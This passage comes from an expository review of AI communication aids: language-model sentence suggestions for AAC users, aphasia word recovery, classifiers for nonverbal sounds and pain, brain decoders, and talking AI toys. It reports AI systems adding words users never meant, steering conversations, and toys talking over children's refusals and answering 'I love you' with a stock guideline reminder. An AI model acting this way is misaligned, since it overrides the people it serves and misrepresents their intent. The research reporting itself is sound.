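where *α* sets the strength of the push. For the speaker's mood, purpose and explicitness, steering the model's earlier layers worked about as well as prompting. For objects in the scene, the researchers had to name them in the prompt or steer a later layer.

Steering could make mistakes harder to notice, because a user can't read a vector the way she can read, and correct, a line in a prompt that describes her as angry. A device that steers would therefore need to display the mood it has assumed.

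Speak Ease, a system built by Xu and colleagues, lets the user choose the mood and the listener. The user speaks, types or picks emojis, and OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests four sentences, which the app can read aloud in a copy of the user's voice. In the developers' example, a man called John conveys "I want to eat pizza". If he selects "happy" and "mom", one suggestion is "Mom, I'm so happy to eat pizza tonight!" If he selects "sad" and "friend", he may get "I feel down today, maybe pizza will help." John didn't say that he wanted pizza tonight or that he wanted it for comfort. The developers instruct the model to keep all of the user's words, but they don't forbid it from adding others.

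Four speech and language pathologists tried the app and discussed it with the researchers. They liked the copied voice. One thought only "a very high-level user" could manage the settings for mood and listener. Another pointed out that typing a word is sometimes faster than reading the suggestions. Xu and colleagues did not test the app with AAC users, so they could not measure how often its sentences matched what a user meant.

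### A model trained on one man's messages

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, lost his speech to a neuromotor disease as a teenager. He types on his phone in large letters and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when he trained a language model on his own conversations and used it every day.

From November 2024 to May 2025, an app saved everything one user typed to people face to face, a total of 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. Within two weeks he noticed that he was censoring himself. He swore less, dropped some of his darker jokes and stopped gossiping with the doorman. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app to avoid leaving a record. He wrote in his diary that he sometimes held back with close friends because he didn't want the model to learn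 a remark from him.

Before training, the team removed the messages Weinberg did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter removed 269 more as offensive. He was happy to lose the swearing because he did not trust a model to swear only when appropriate. The team then cut each remaining message at every possible point, so "hello, how are you?" became three sentence-completion exercises. After training several models on these exercises, they kept OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini because Weinberg thought it sounded most like him. Training it cost about $120. The model was more polite than Weinberg, partly because he had been more polite than usual while the app was recording.

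He then used the model for three months. Each time he pressed the space bar, a possible continuation appeared in grey after his cursor. He could ignore it and keep typing, or tap a word to accept everything up to that point. The model's input included only the message he was writing, not the earlier conversation.

He accepted suggestions in 153 of his 6,564 messages, or about one in 43. He took an average of 7.5 suggested words in each of those messages, though most often he took only one, and the most he took was 55. He wrote those messages at 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 without suggestions. The speeds varied a great deal, and he chose when to accept, so the suggestions may have caused only part of the difference. In his diary, he rated the suggestions' helpfulness at 3.6 out of 5 on average, and his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.9.

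He accepted every word offered in 114 of the 153 messages, which Weinberg and colleagues take as a sign that the model matched his intentions well. But this figure excludes messages in which he accepted nothing. While helping a friend fix some code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, totaling five words. During two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions he received, for messages such as asking where the priority line was.

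The model did best when he was explaining his research. At one meeting he took 74 words from it and felt that it helped him "shine". Once, on an underground train with no signal, he waited until the next station to answer a question about his work so that the model could help. The model also handled his mixture of English and Argentine Spanish. He wrote one 25-word message to a Venezuelan acquaintance by typing eight words and accepting the rest.

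Other suggestions were accurate but unwelcome. After he typed a couple of words about his family history, the model filled in details he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. It brought up his religious background while he was introducing himself to an academic. People read his screen as he types, so they sometimes mistook these suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. Although the model had contributed to about 2% of his messages, a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

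While he was describing another researcher's study, the model suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." He had not originally meant to say this, but he accepted it because it was true and useful. He could read the words, check them against what he knew and easily decline them, so accepting them made the sentence his, much as saying "exactly" does when a friend finishes someone's sentence. He also noticed that the model's suggestions gradually steered his conversations towards familiar topics and phrases, which is harder to catch because each suggestion may be acceptable by itself.

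This is one man's experience, and he helped build the system. He also reads easily, has no cognitive impairment and types with his hands on an ordinary phone keyboard. Someone who types two words a minute could not have dismissed 130 suggestions with so little effort.

### Recovering the intended word

A fragment from someone with aphasia may contain the wrong words. A common symptom is anomia, or difficulty finding the names of things, which often leads people to talk around the missing word or substitute another. Someone telling the story of Cinderella might say "queen" when they mean "godmother", and a model that rebuilt the sentence around "queen" would get the meaning wrong.

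Kim, Storaï and Hwang (2024), in *Intended Target Identification for Anomia Patients with Gradient-based Selective Augmentation*, trained a model to identify what people with anomia are trying to name from their flawed descriptions. They first looked at people trying to identify half-remembered films. Deleting a single sentence from a description improved the search about 40% of the time, so people often include clues that make the search worse.

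Their method has two steps. First, they calculate how strongly each word in a description affects the model's answer. They keep the most influential 5%, which are usually the real clues, and randomly delete some of the other influential words. This trains the model not to rely on any one of those words, which helps when some of them are mistakes. Second, they find descriptions the model still gets badly wrong and add its top guesses as extra training answers, since those guesses often share useful features with the right one.

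Researchers tested a model on recordings of people with aphasia retelling Cinderella. They hid each wrong word and asked the model for the word the speaker had wanted. They counted how often its first guess was right and how often the right word was among its first five guesses.

| | First guess right | In first five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without the two steps | 40% | 61% |
| With both steps | 43% | 65% |
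| GPT-4 | 32% | 49% |
| With both steps, harder test | 33% | 54% |

Speakers often corrected themselves. If someone said the wrong word and then "slipper", the model could copy "slipper". For the harder test, Kim and colleagues therefore deleted the intended word wherever it appeared nearby. The comparison with GPT-4 is out of date, and today's general models may do better.

Even the harder test is easier than conversation. The speakers were telling Cinderella, a familiar story, so whoever transcribed the recordings could usually tell which word a speaker had wanted, and the model had examples of other people telling the same story. The test also marked the wrong word for the model. When the woman said "Monday" but meant Wednesday, nothing in her sentence marked the mistake. Even if someone had marked it, a model could list any five days of the week and include the right one 71% of the time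 without any information about her plans.

### Asking "do you mean…?"

People with aphasia had told Mao and colleagues that it helps when relatives who are unsure ask what they mean, so the researchers built such a question into the first of four prototypes. The user says or types a word, and the program draws a picture of it and asks if that is what they meant. If they answer no, it offers three alternatives, each with a picture.

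Eight people tried all four prototypes in two one-hour video calls, with the researchers working the controls. One woman said "Sunday" and got a picture of an ice-cream sundae. She was pleased, because otherwise she would not have known that she could be misunderstood. She found the extra steps tiring but necessary. But a man who entered "soup" got a picture of a book labelled "noun". Another participant spent five minutes looking for a word and got only as far as "sheet"; "seat", "blanket" and "pillow" were also wrong.

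The second prototype offered three sentences based on two to four keywords and the user's choice of a request, a question or a statement of fact. A man who usually answers in single words called the results "beautiful". But a woman who wanted to ask an employee about buying a ticket entered "employee, date, theater" and was offered "Is the employee scheduled to work at the theater today?" The third prototype corrected whole sentences. When the same woman tried to thank her friend Michelle for treating her to dinner, it produced "Michelle thank you at the diner last night." The fourth turned the user's answers to questions about an event into a diary entry.

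Mao and colleagues did not count how often the output was right, so their study shows what kinds of error occur but not how common they are. Several participants wanted shorter sentences, even though the researchers had told the second prototype to use no more than ten words.

A confirming question works only if the person will say no to a wrong guess. One man in the study's first round of interviews said that after several failed attempts he gives up, or agrees with people even when they have misunderstood him. Suppose that when he is fresh he says yes to 95% of correct guesses and 5% of wrong ones. His yes then multiplies the odds that a guess is right by 19. If he is worn out and still says yes to 95% of correct guesses, but now also to 60% of wrong ones, his yes multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. A program could check for this by occasionally showing him a picture that is plainly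 wrong. If he accepts it, the program should stop asking and try again later.

### When the recogniser mishears

Many people with aphasia would rather talk than type, partly because a stroke often weakens one hand. A speech recogniser then has to turn what they say into text before a language model can process it. In Mao and colleagues' sessions, the recogniser transcribed a woman's "olives" as "always" and a man's "apple" as a vulgar insult. The woman also repeated words when she was nervous, and the recogniser transcribed the repetitions.

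Those errors are easy to spot. A worse one happened when a man said, "I go to London for to eat, and it is awesome." The speech recogniser transcribed "for to eat" as "for Eid", the Muslim festival, and the language model wrote a summary about a memorable celebration. Both outputs were plausible, and the summary hid the transcription error.

Recognisers also correct some slips by choosing words that make sense together. The woman who had asked for olives tried another of the prototypes and was surprised at how well OpenAI's Whisper understood her, since her words often come out wrong. The same process can replace another person's sentence instead of repairing it. The speech pathologists who tried Speak Ease had a related worry about dysarthria, unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, because it often gets worse as a disease progresses. These are individual cases, and neither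 study measured an error rate.

### Whose message is it?

*AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) argues by analogy that some uses of language models in speech devices repeat the problem of facilitated communication. Blind tests of that older method overwhelmingly traced the messages to the helper.

They simulated two examples with ChatGPT. In the first, the device listens to the other person and answers without any input from its owner. When the other person complains about the rain and mentions a pub crawl, the model sympathises and asks whether the pubs have been chosen. In the second, someone has entered a profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. Whenever she presses "next", the device makes a remark about one of these interests. The profile may reflect her own interests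 or only what her carer thinks she likes.

The comparison is convincing for devices like these but much weaker for Weinberg's app, where the user begins each message, reads the suggestion and can stop it at any word. Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that the comparison holds for every device with a language model, and they distinguish a user who understands and chooses a message from one who doesn't know what message the device is producing.

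Software is also easier to check than a facilitator's hand. It can log every selection the user made and every word the model added, and its designers can control what information it has. They could give it random symbols in place of Nadia's. If the sentences sound just as sensible as before, sensible sentences are no evidence that she chose the symbols deliberately. But a log can't show whether she understood the sentence the device spoke for her.

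The speech pathologists in Xu and colleagues' study raised the comparison with facilitated communication themselves. One said that a court would question a statement if an AI seemed to have led the conversation. Another suggested filtering out vocabulary about abuse, so that the software could not generate an allegation the person did not intend. But that filter could also stop a person from reporting abuse. It would be safer to keep the words available and turn off the suggestions, so that the person selected any words they used to talk about abuse.

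The main reply to these worries is that slow speech also takes control away from people. A joke that arrives three minutes late isn't funny, and a person who is still typing when the subject changes misses the chance to contribute. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which AAC users accepted less control over their words to deliver humorous comments in time. One woman with aphasia told Mao and colleagues that people turn to her husband for answers when they only need to wait for her to finish. If her husband would otherwise answer for her, an AI-completed sentence that is close to what she means may well be more hers than his answer.

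This is a good reason to let people accept a rough version of what they meant, but not to make that choice for them. A user who knowingly accepts a rough version of a joke is using her judgment. If she is describing her symptoms to a doctor and accepts a rough version because she is too tired to correct it, the doctor needs to give her more time. A device could let her switch between long suggestions for small talk and single words, or no suggestions, for anything that matters.

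Young children are a harder case because they may not have a finished thought to express. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist looking at a photograph with a child who uses a speech device. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous". She asks who the story is about, and the child selects "me" and, after another question, "Mom". A language model could turn those three words into a polished story, but the child would lose practice in working out what happened and how to tell it. Nobody has yet measured this effect, but it seems likely enough to justify showing the child's own words first and using any longer version for comparison.

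### Measuring whether the meaning survived

Engineers often score generated text by word error rate, the number of words someone would have to change, add or delete to get the intended sentence, divided by the number of words in that sentence. Suppose a man means "I don't want to go out." If the device says "I do want to go out", one word in six is wrong, so the error rate is 17%. If it says "I'd rather stay in", the error rate is 100%, even though that sentence conveys what he meant and the first could lead someone to take him out against his wishes.

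Frisch and colleagues propose combining three other kinds of measurement. The first scores how close the AI's output is in meaning to the intended sentence, using a language model as judge or comparing numerical representations of the two. This would handle the man's case better, but it requires already knowing the intended sentence. In a laboratory, the researcher can give the user a sentence to copy, but in home use the intended sentence is unknown.

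The second measurement therefore comes from the user. Researchers would track how often people correct a suggestion, and distinguish the suggestions they accept as close enough from those they feel they must edit. Users could also review their logs afterwards and rate each message's accuracy and how much control they had over it. However, Weinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants influenced both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. A user who rates a message a week later may sincerely remember meaning what the model proposed. As with the AI proxies for treatment choices, the remedy is to record the user's intention before any suggestion appears, even if that record is only a choice between pictures.

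The third is whether the message achieved its purpose, such as whether a user got what they asked for. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) suggest a closely related check for expressive speech. The user reports what they meant to convey, the listener reports what they received, and the researchers examine the difference between the two by standards the user has set. This would catch a message that was accurate on the screen but sounded sarcastic in a synthetic voice.

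Frisch and colleagues also want tests with freely composed messages and with names, passwords and other words that are hard to predict. A system tuned to likely sentences does well on predictable messages, but its users need it most when they have something surprising to say, such as that the new carer frightens them.

Someone still has to try these proposals with the people who are hardest to understand. Nadia can't rate a sentence she can't read, so the first two measurements are of little use to her. The third could work as a message-passing test. A researcher could show her which of four toys is in a box, keep this from both her aide and the device, and see whether the aide uses her message to pick the right toy more than one time in four. Her wish about the onion is harder to test because the researcher can't set the right answer beforehand. Her aide can only take the onion out and see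 whether she eats the sandwich.

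## Machine readings of sounds, movements and brain signals

Nadia can touch symbols to communicate, but many people who speak little use few symbols or none, and those around them rely on signals such as a squeal, a stiffened leg or a turned head. Engineers have trained software to label such signals, and neuroscientists have looked for answers in the brain activity of patients who cannot move at all.

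### How a mother's labels train a classifier

Suppose a boy called Sam hums, shrieks and growls, and his mother can usually tell why. She records a few hundred of his sounds and labels each one "request", "protest", "pain" or "delight". A program turns every recording into a list of numbers for its pitch, loudness and other qualities, and a classifier uses those numbers to calculate a probability for each label. Training adjusts the classifier to lower its log loss, the score that Chan and colleagues gave their simulated observers, but with the mother's labels in place of the truth:

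*L* = −Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*).

Here *xᵢ* is the list of numbers for recording *i*, and *yᵢ* is the label Sam's mother gave it. The developer then runs the classifier on recordings left out of training and counts how often its most probable label matches the mother's. Classifiers for movement work the same way, but the numbers describe the body instead of the voice.

Neither the formula nor the test includes what Sam meant. A score of 100% would mean perfect agreement with his mother, including on the sounds she misunderstands.

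Suppose there are only two labels, she is right 80% of the time, and the classifier's labels match hers 75% of the time. If they match equally often when she is right and when she is wrong, the classifier is right about Sam 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). But its accuracy could be as high as 95%, if its labels differ from hers on every sound she got wrong, or as low as 55%, if they differ only on sounds she got right. Adding thousands more recordings with her labels would not narrow that range.

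Her labels can also become true. If she answers a certain growl with juice every day, Sam may learn to growl for juice. That is good for Sam, but it doesn't show what the first growls meant.

### Eight people and 7,077 sounds

*ReCANVo* (Johnson, Narain and colleagues, 2023) describes a public database of sounds from eight people aged 6 to 23, all with fewer than ten spoken words. Their diagnoses included autism, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. Over 4 to 64 weeks, each wore or sat near a small recorder in daily life while a close relative tapped labels on a phone. Every family had the same six labels: delight, frustration, dysregulation (a more general distress or discomfort), self-talk, request and social. They could add up to four of their own. Most labels describe a mood or purpose without specifying what the person wanted or meant. Of the 7,077 sounds, only seven are labelled "tablet"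 and four "hunger".

The researchers asked relatives to label only sounds they could interpret confidently. This excludes wild guesses but also the sounds that puzzle the family, so any accuracy figure covers only the sounds that are easier to interpret. To catch errors, a researcher listened to the surrounding audio for remarks such as "Is this the snack you wanted?" This would reveal that a parent had tapped the wrong label by accident, but not that the parent had misunderstood the sound, because the remark and the label come from the same guess. Johnson and colleagues accept that a reading of a sound "remains, at best, an interpretation".

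Classifiers do best when they learn one person at a time. For the same project, Narain, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Modeling of Real-World Vocalizations from Nonverbal Individuals*, built a separate model for each of three people to distinguish five kinds of sound. Averaged over the five kinds, the models recognised 75%, 53% and 79% of the sounds, compared with 20% for guessing. Narain, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Real-World Affective and Communicative Nonverbal Vocalizations From Minimally Speaking Individuals*, reported results above chance for all eight people, with four or five labels each.

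Training a model on other people's sounds helps surprisingly little. In *Transfer Learning with Real-World Nonverbal Vocalizations from Minimally Speaking Individuals*, researchers trained models on several sound collections, then adapted them to each of eight people. For only two of the eight did this work better than training a model on that person's sounds alone.

Shah and Johnson (2025), in *N-CORE*, trained models on everyone's sounds together, and the best model chose the right label out of seven 67% of the time. The most common label makes up about 29% of those sounds, so the model did better than always choosing that label, but it may not have learned what the sounds mean. Similar models could tell which of the eight people was making a sound 95% of the time, and the labels were unevenly spread among them. If one boy supplied most of the "frustrated" sounds, a model could do well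 on that label just by recognising him. Shah and Johnson also made a balanced set of 700 sounds in which no one person supplied most of the sounds for any label. Accuracy on that set was 35%, compared with 14% for guessing, though the much smaller training set must explain some of the drop. Márquez Villacís, D’Asaro and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adaptability of Large Speech Models to Non-Verbal Vocalization Task*, adapted OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to the same database in 2025 and reached about 60% accuracy with six labels.

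A model can also learn to predict labels from background noise. If Sam's mother labels most of his requests in the kitchen, the model may learn to associate the hum of the fridge with requests. In a student project, *A Vocal-Cue Interpreter for Minimally Verbal Individuals*, Dutta, Jayasekara and colleagues (2024) noticed that their models did much better on recording sessions that were partly in the training data, probably because of background noise. They therefore kept some whole sessions for testing. For the two people they studied, the models then scored 0.71 and 0.58 on F1, a measure that combines missed sounds with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Any product for home use should have to pass a test like this, because it will have to interpret sounds from sessions that were not in its training data.

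There is some evidence that the relatives' labels reflect more than family habit. *Affective ratings of nonverbal vocalizations produced by minimally-speaking individuals* (2022) collected 78,624 ratings from listeners who knew nothing of the context. The listeners still heard differences, in the expected direction, in how excited and how pleasant the kinds of sound were. So a stranger can often tell delight from frustration, but not what a request is for. Somebody who laughs when frightened would mislead both the stranger and the software.

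Predicting how a parent would interpret a sound is still useful. In *Interfaces and Models for Improved Understanding*, Narain wanted to help people outside the family, who often understand these sounds poorly. A new night carer would do better with a rough estimate of the mother's judgment than with nothing, as long as the screen shows "his mother would probably call this a request" rather than "I want something".

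### What classroom staff saw

Herbuela, Karita and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning-based investigation on the inclusion of location and weather parameters*, studied 20 Japanese schoolchildren with severe or profound intellectual disabilities, most of whom also had severe physical disabilities. They identified 292 behaviours in 105 filmed sessions and sorted them into seven categories: calling, responding, emotion, interest, refusal, selecting, and bodily needs such as thirst or sleepiness.

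Five experts assigned the categories and discussed their disagreements until they mostly agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but a behaviour the experts first read differently may be ambiguous, and the final label doesn't show that. Two people then went through the video in slow motion and noted which movements each behaviour involved, such as gazing, reaching or smiling. The classifiers received these notes rather than the video, along with the child's sex and diagnosis and, in some versions, the time, place and weather.

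With all seven categories, the classifiers averaged 44% correct. They tended to misclassify bodily needs as responses and selecting as interest. These errors are serious because a child who is thirsty or has just made a choice needs someone to act. When the researchers merged the categories into three, accuracy was 69%. With two, which roughly separated behaviour that called for action from behaviour that didn't, it was 67%.

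Adding time, place and weather raised the two-way figure from 62% to 72%. Some of the gain came from useful context, since a restless child at 11:40 is more likely to be hungry than one at 1:30. However, the researchers split the behaviours into training and test sets without keeping each child's together, so the same child could appear in both. A sensor reading from a particular classroom on a particular morning may therefore have identified the child.

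A label can also measure what adults want a child to do. In *Acoustic Markers of Engagement in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hong, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), seven autistic children aged three to seven played maths games at home with a robot. Annotators marked a child as engaged when the child listened or responded to the robot, used the tablet or looked to a caregiver for guidance. By this definition, a child who uses the tablet but would rather be outside counts as engaged, while one absorbed in the robot's wheels may not. The children's voices were smoother and clearer when they were labelled engaged, but the differences were small. Given one engaged clip and one disengaged clip, the best single feature would identify the engaged one only about 57% of the time.

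### Pain in dementia

Researchers have made the most progress with pain in people with dementia. Many people with mild or moderate dementia can still say that something hurts, so staff should ask first. For those who can't, nurses use observer scales, and one of the best known is Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD). A nurse gives zero to two points each for laboured breathing, moaning or calling out, facial expression, body language, and how hard the person is to console. Its developers found that scores fell after residents took painkillers.

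PAINAD also responds to other kinds of distress. Jordan and colleagues, who tested it in Britain in 2011, judged 13 of 79 people with severe dementia to be in pain. The scale flagged 12 of those 13 (92%), but it also flagged about 26 of the other 66, correctly clearing only 61% of them. Many of those 26 were upset for other reasons. A nurse who treats every high score as pain would often give painkillers to people who are lonely or frightened.

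PainChek, an Australian phone app, automates part of this. The camera looks for nine facial movements associated with pain, such as a lowered brow. The carer then answers 33 more questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour and health. In its developers' studies, the app detected pain in 96% of the cases rated as painful on the Abbey Pain Scale, and no pain in 91% of the rest. This is impressive agreement, but the Abbey scale is also a form that an observer fills in, and the scale's developers had checked it against nurses' overall impressions. If nurses regularly overlook pain in residents who go quiet and still, the app could overlook it too and still agree with the Abbey scale just as often.

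Taati and colleagues in Toronto found in 2019 that standard face-reading programs were worse at locating the eyes, mouth and other landmarks in older people with dementia than in older people without it. A program that misplaces the brow can't measure whether it has lowered. Researchers can label pain more reliably by filming people at rest and again while a physiotherapist moves a sore joint, because the label then depends on the event rather than on someone's impression of the face. The label can still be wrong, since the movement may not hurt that day.

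### Answers from the brain

Some patients who seem unresponsive after a brain injury can follow instructions in their heads. In 2010 Monti, Owen and colleagues scanned the brains of 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness while asking them to imagine playing tennis and then walking around a familiar place. The two tasks activate different parts of the brain, and five patients showed the expected patterns. The researchers then asked one of the five to imagine tennis for yes and walking for no, and asked him six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. Five of the scans matched the correct answer and the sixth showed no clear response. Someone guessing would get five answers right in a row about 3% of the time.

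A blank result is much harder to interpret than a positive one. Bodien and colleagues reported in 2024 that 60 of 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside did follow them when tested in a scanner or with electrodes on the scalp. But the same brain tests detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, so they missed most of the people already known to respond. A family therefore cannot conclude from a blank result that the patient is unaware.

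A retracted study of four people with ALS, who could no longer move even their eyes, is a warning about inferring answers from brain signals. In 2017 Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that the patients had answered yes-or-no questions through a cap that uses infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. About 70% of the answers to questions with known answers were right, and the patients also appeared to report that they were happy. One family asked a father whether his daughter should marry her boyfriend, and the system returned "no" nine times out of ten. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the answers were better than chance. If he is right, the system did not reveal the father's view of the marriage. The journal retracted the paper in 2019 after an inquiry by Germany's main research funder criticised gaps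 in the data and recordings. Birbaumer defended the findings.

Researchers can now decode whole sentences using electrodes inside the brain. In a 2025 study in *Cell*, Kunz and colleagues worked with four people with severe paralysis. When the volunteers silently imagined saying sentences, the system decoded up to 74% of the words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. Imagining speech tired them less than trying to speak. But when they silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder could pick up number words that nobody had asked them to communicate.

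The team tested two safeguards against broadcasting private thoughts. The first was to train a decoder to ignore inner speech and respond only when the person tried to speak. The second kept decoding off until the person imagined a phrase unlikely to come up by accident, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. Both suit people who know what they want to say, but a man with dementia might forget the phrase, and a woman with aphasia who means Wednesday may think "Monday" in her inner speech as well as say it aloud. The volunteers could also tell the researchers when a sentence was wrong, which the patients in Monti's scanner could not easily do.

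### What could prove a reading wrong

One way to check a reading is to act on it and see whether the person settles. Herbuela and colleagues describe a man in a nursing home who made sounds and kept bending and straightening his right leg. A caregiver saw on the clock that it was 11:40 and told him that he was hungry and that she would prepare his lunch. He stopped before he had eaten anything, so he may have wanted someone to talk to him. She could test this by sometimes sitting with him for a few minutes without mentioning food. If he stops moving his leg then too, hunger was probably the wrong label.

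The best evidence of this kind concerns pain. In 2011 Husebo and colleagues published a trial with 352 Norwegian nursing-home residents who had dementia and were often agitated. Randomly chosen units gave painkillers on a fixed plan for eight weeks, while the others continued their usual care. Agitation fell more in the treated units and rose again after the treatment stopped. Strong painkillers can make people drowsy, which can be mistaken for calm, but most of the treated residents got only paracetamol. The result shows that staff had been missing pain in some residents, but it doesn't identify which ones. To find out whether a particular resident has untreated pain, her doctor could prescribe paracetamol for some weeks and a placebo for others, and have a nurse who doesn't know which is which rate her agitation each day.

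If a person can give some kind of yes and no, staff can check how reliably those answers are read by asking questions with known answers. Suppose a brain decoder gets 80% of them right. If staff then ask about a wish five times and take the majority answer, they will be right about 94% of the time, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because a decoder that drifts towards "no" could return "no" nine times out of ten whatever the question. Asking half of the questions the other way round would expose this, since someone who means "no" to "Should she marry?" should answer "yes" to "Should she stay single?"

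Nobody can ask Sam such questions, but his later choices can replace his mother's taps as labels. Each time he growls, she could offer him a choice between juice and a cracker. A developer could then test the classifier against those choices, or train it on them from the start. If the screen shows "juice" but Sam takes the cracker four days out of five, the label is probably wrong, even if his mother was sure when she tapped it.

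## Observations of young children with talking AI

Most three-year-olds can talk, so they give a machine more evidence of what they want than Sam's growls do. But speech recognisers often get their words wrong, and even a correct transcript can mislead. A girl who holds out an empty hand and says "here's your cake" is pretending. If she goes quiet after a question, she may be thinking or bored, or she may have walked away. A microphone doesn't pick up a nod or a pointed finger. She may also ask for the train song and then want the dinosaur one before the first verse is over, so even a correct guess may come too late.

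Companies now sell soft toys that use a language model to talk with children. Spichak's *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* cites an estimate that worldwide sales of toys with built-in AI reached 22 million in 2025. There is little research on these toys. A Cambridge team looking for earlier work found only seven studies, all published before such language models became common.

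### Fourteen children and Gabbo

The team, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, published their own study in March 2026. They filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio Interactive. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's paper on the play sessions, gives the children's ages as three to five. The researchers kept the group small to watch closely, so the study shows what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

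Gabbo was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. Spichak reports that when another child told the toy it was time to go to sleep, it answered that it did not sleep. Both replies were true, but neither child had asked for a fact. The first probably wanted Gabbo to pretend to unwrap the present and act delighted, and the second wanted to pretend to put it to bed.

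The toy was also bad at taking turns in conversation. It sometimes ignored children's interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

The best-known exchange involved a five-year-old called Charlotte. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) reports that she told Gabbo about her family and the heart she had drawn to represent them, and offered it a couple of kisses. Then she said, "Gabbo, I love you." The toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

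Charlotte had been talking about the people she loves, so she was probably including Gabbo among them and hoping for a warm reply. She may also have wanted to know whether a toy can love anyone, since the children in the study were curious about what Gabbo could perceive. Gibson doesn't think a toy should claim to love a child back. In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), she suggests the toy might call the remark sweet, explain that it is only a toy without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug. That reply would suit either reading of what Charlotte wanted, though Gibson says designers would need to try it with families first.

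A three-year-old boy told the toy, "I'm sad." According to Dezeen, it misheard this as "you're sad", told him not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and asked what they should talk about next. He was probably asking for comfort, or for someone to ask what was wrong, though he may only have been trying out the word. Asking "Are you sad?" would have been suitable in either case, since it would have let him repeat that he was sad and taken only one turn if he was playing.

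The mishearing doesn't fully excuse the reply. If the boy had said "you're sad", he might have been starting a game in which he looked after Gabbo, and the toy would not have played along. Goodacre worries that children may tell such a toy about their feelings instead of an adult, and then get comfort from neither. When a child might be sad, asking "Shall we tell Mummy?" may be the toy's most useful reply.

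All these accounts of what the children wanted are guesses by adults. The later interviews could help, but a three-year-old may be unable to explain what he wanted when he said something half an hour earlier.

### "Go to bed"

Older children, who speak more clearly, had similar trouble. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (April 2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues observed eight children aged 6 to 11 in two sessions. The children played in small groups with adults, using Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. The researchers analysed about 262 minutes of video and the toys' conversation logs.

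The conversations broke down for several reasons. The toys kept talking when children interrupted, and they answered requests for music by telling children to use the company's app, which two boys called advertising. They also lost track of what the children had asked for. One girl, Nina, asked Grem for a story and then told it to continue, but got silence or a question such as "What would you like to do today?" She couldn't tell whether it was thinking, asleep or broken. She shook it, asked if it was awake, and eventually concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

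The children tried hard to repair these conversations before giving up. They repeated themselves, spoke louder and held the toys close to their faces, and some banged on a toy's head. A boy called Joon first politely asked for a different song, then said "stop" several times, and then tried "go to sleep". Two other boys, Elias and Owen, told Grok, "Stop. You're arrested." When that failed too, they gave in to the toy's constant offers of something funny and asked it for jokes, which worked for a while.

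The adults had taught the children to end a conversation by saying "go to sleep". Elias told the toy "Go to bed", then asked it to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept offering him things to do. He finally told it that he just wanted it to go to sleep right now. This included the phrase he had been taught, but it doesn't seem to have worked, because the toy shut down only after an adult helped. Elias said afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

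Elias was refusing to go on, but the toy's software could not treat his words as a refusal, so the problem went beyond speech recognition. The software stopped for only one phrase and continued in response to almost anything else. The researchers had asked for the children's assent as well as their parents' permission, and any child could leave the study at any time, but none of them could reliably silence the toy by saying "stop".

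The makers may have chosen a fixed phrase because children shout "stop" in games, as Elias and Owen did when they pretended to arrest Grok, and a toy that shut down every time would be annoying. But this only makes "stop" an uncertain signal. If talking over a refusal is four times as bad as an unwanted pause, the toy should pause whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the child wants it to. "Go to bed" surely exceeds that threshold. A child who was only playing can start the toy talking again with a word. Even the child in the Cambridge study who was putting Gabbo to bed would have been happier if it had yawned and gone quiet.

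Three-year-olds often refuse without words, by turning away or pushing a toy under a cushion. A toy with only a microphone can't detect these refusals, so it needs an off button that a small child can find and press.

When a toy ignores refusals, its logs can also mislead its makers. Software that measured enjoyment by minutes of conversation would count the time Elias spent trying to end the conversation, as well as the time children spent teasing the toys. As the toys kept failing, some children called them dumb or threatened to throw them in the ocean, and the toys answered warmly or apologised. Joon later drew Grok in the water and explained that this was a punishment for not listening.

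Dangol and colleagues saw these children only twice, with adults present and toys from a single company. With a week of practice, Elias might have learned to say exactly "go to sleep", or he might have stopped trying. An observer who arrived after he stopped would have seen a boy listening quietly to his toy.

### Asking when unsure

An experimental storytelling system handled misunderstandings much better. In *Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), ten children aged six to eight made up stories at home with an AI agent. They scanned toys and tokens with a phone to choose characters, places, objects and feelings, then talked with the agent about what should happen. Each session lasted about half an hour.

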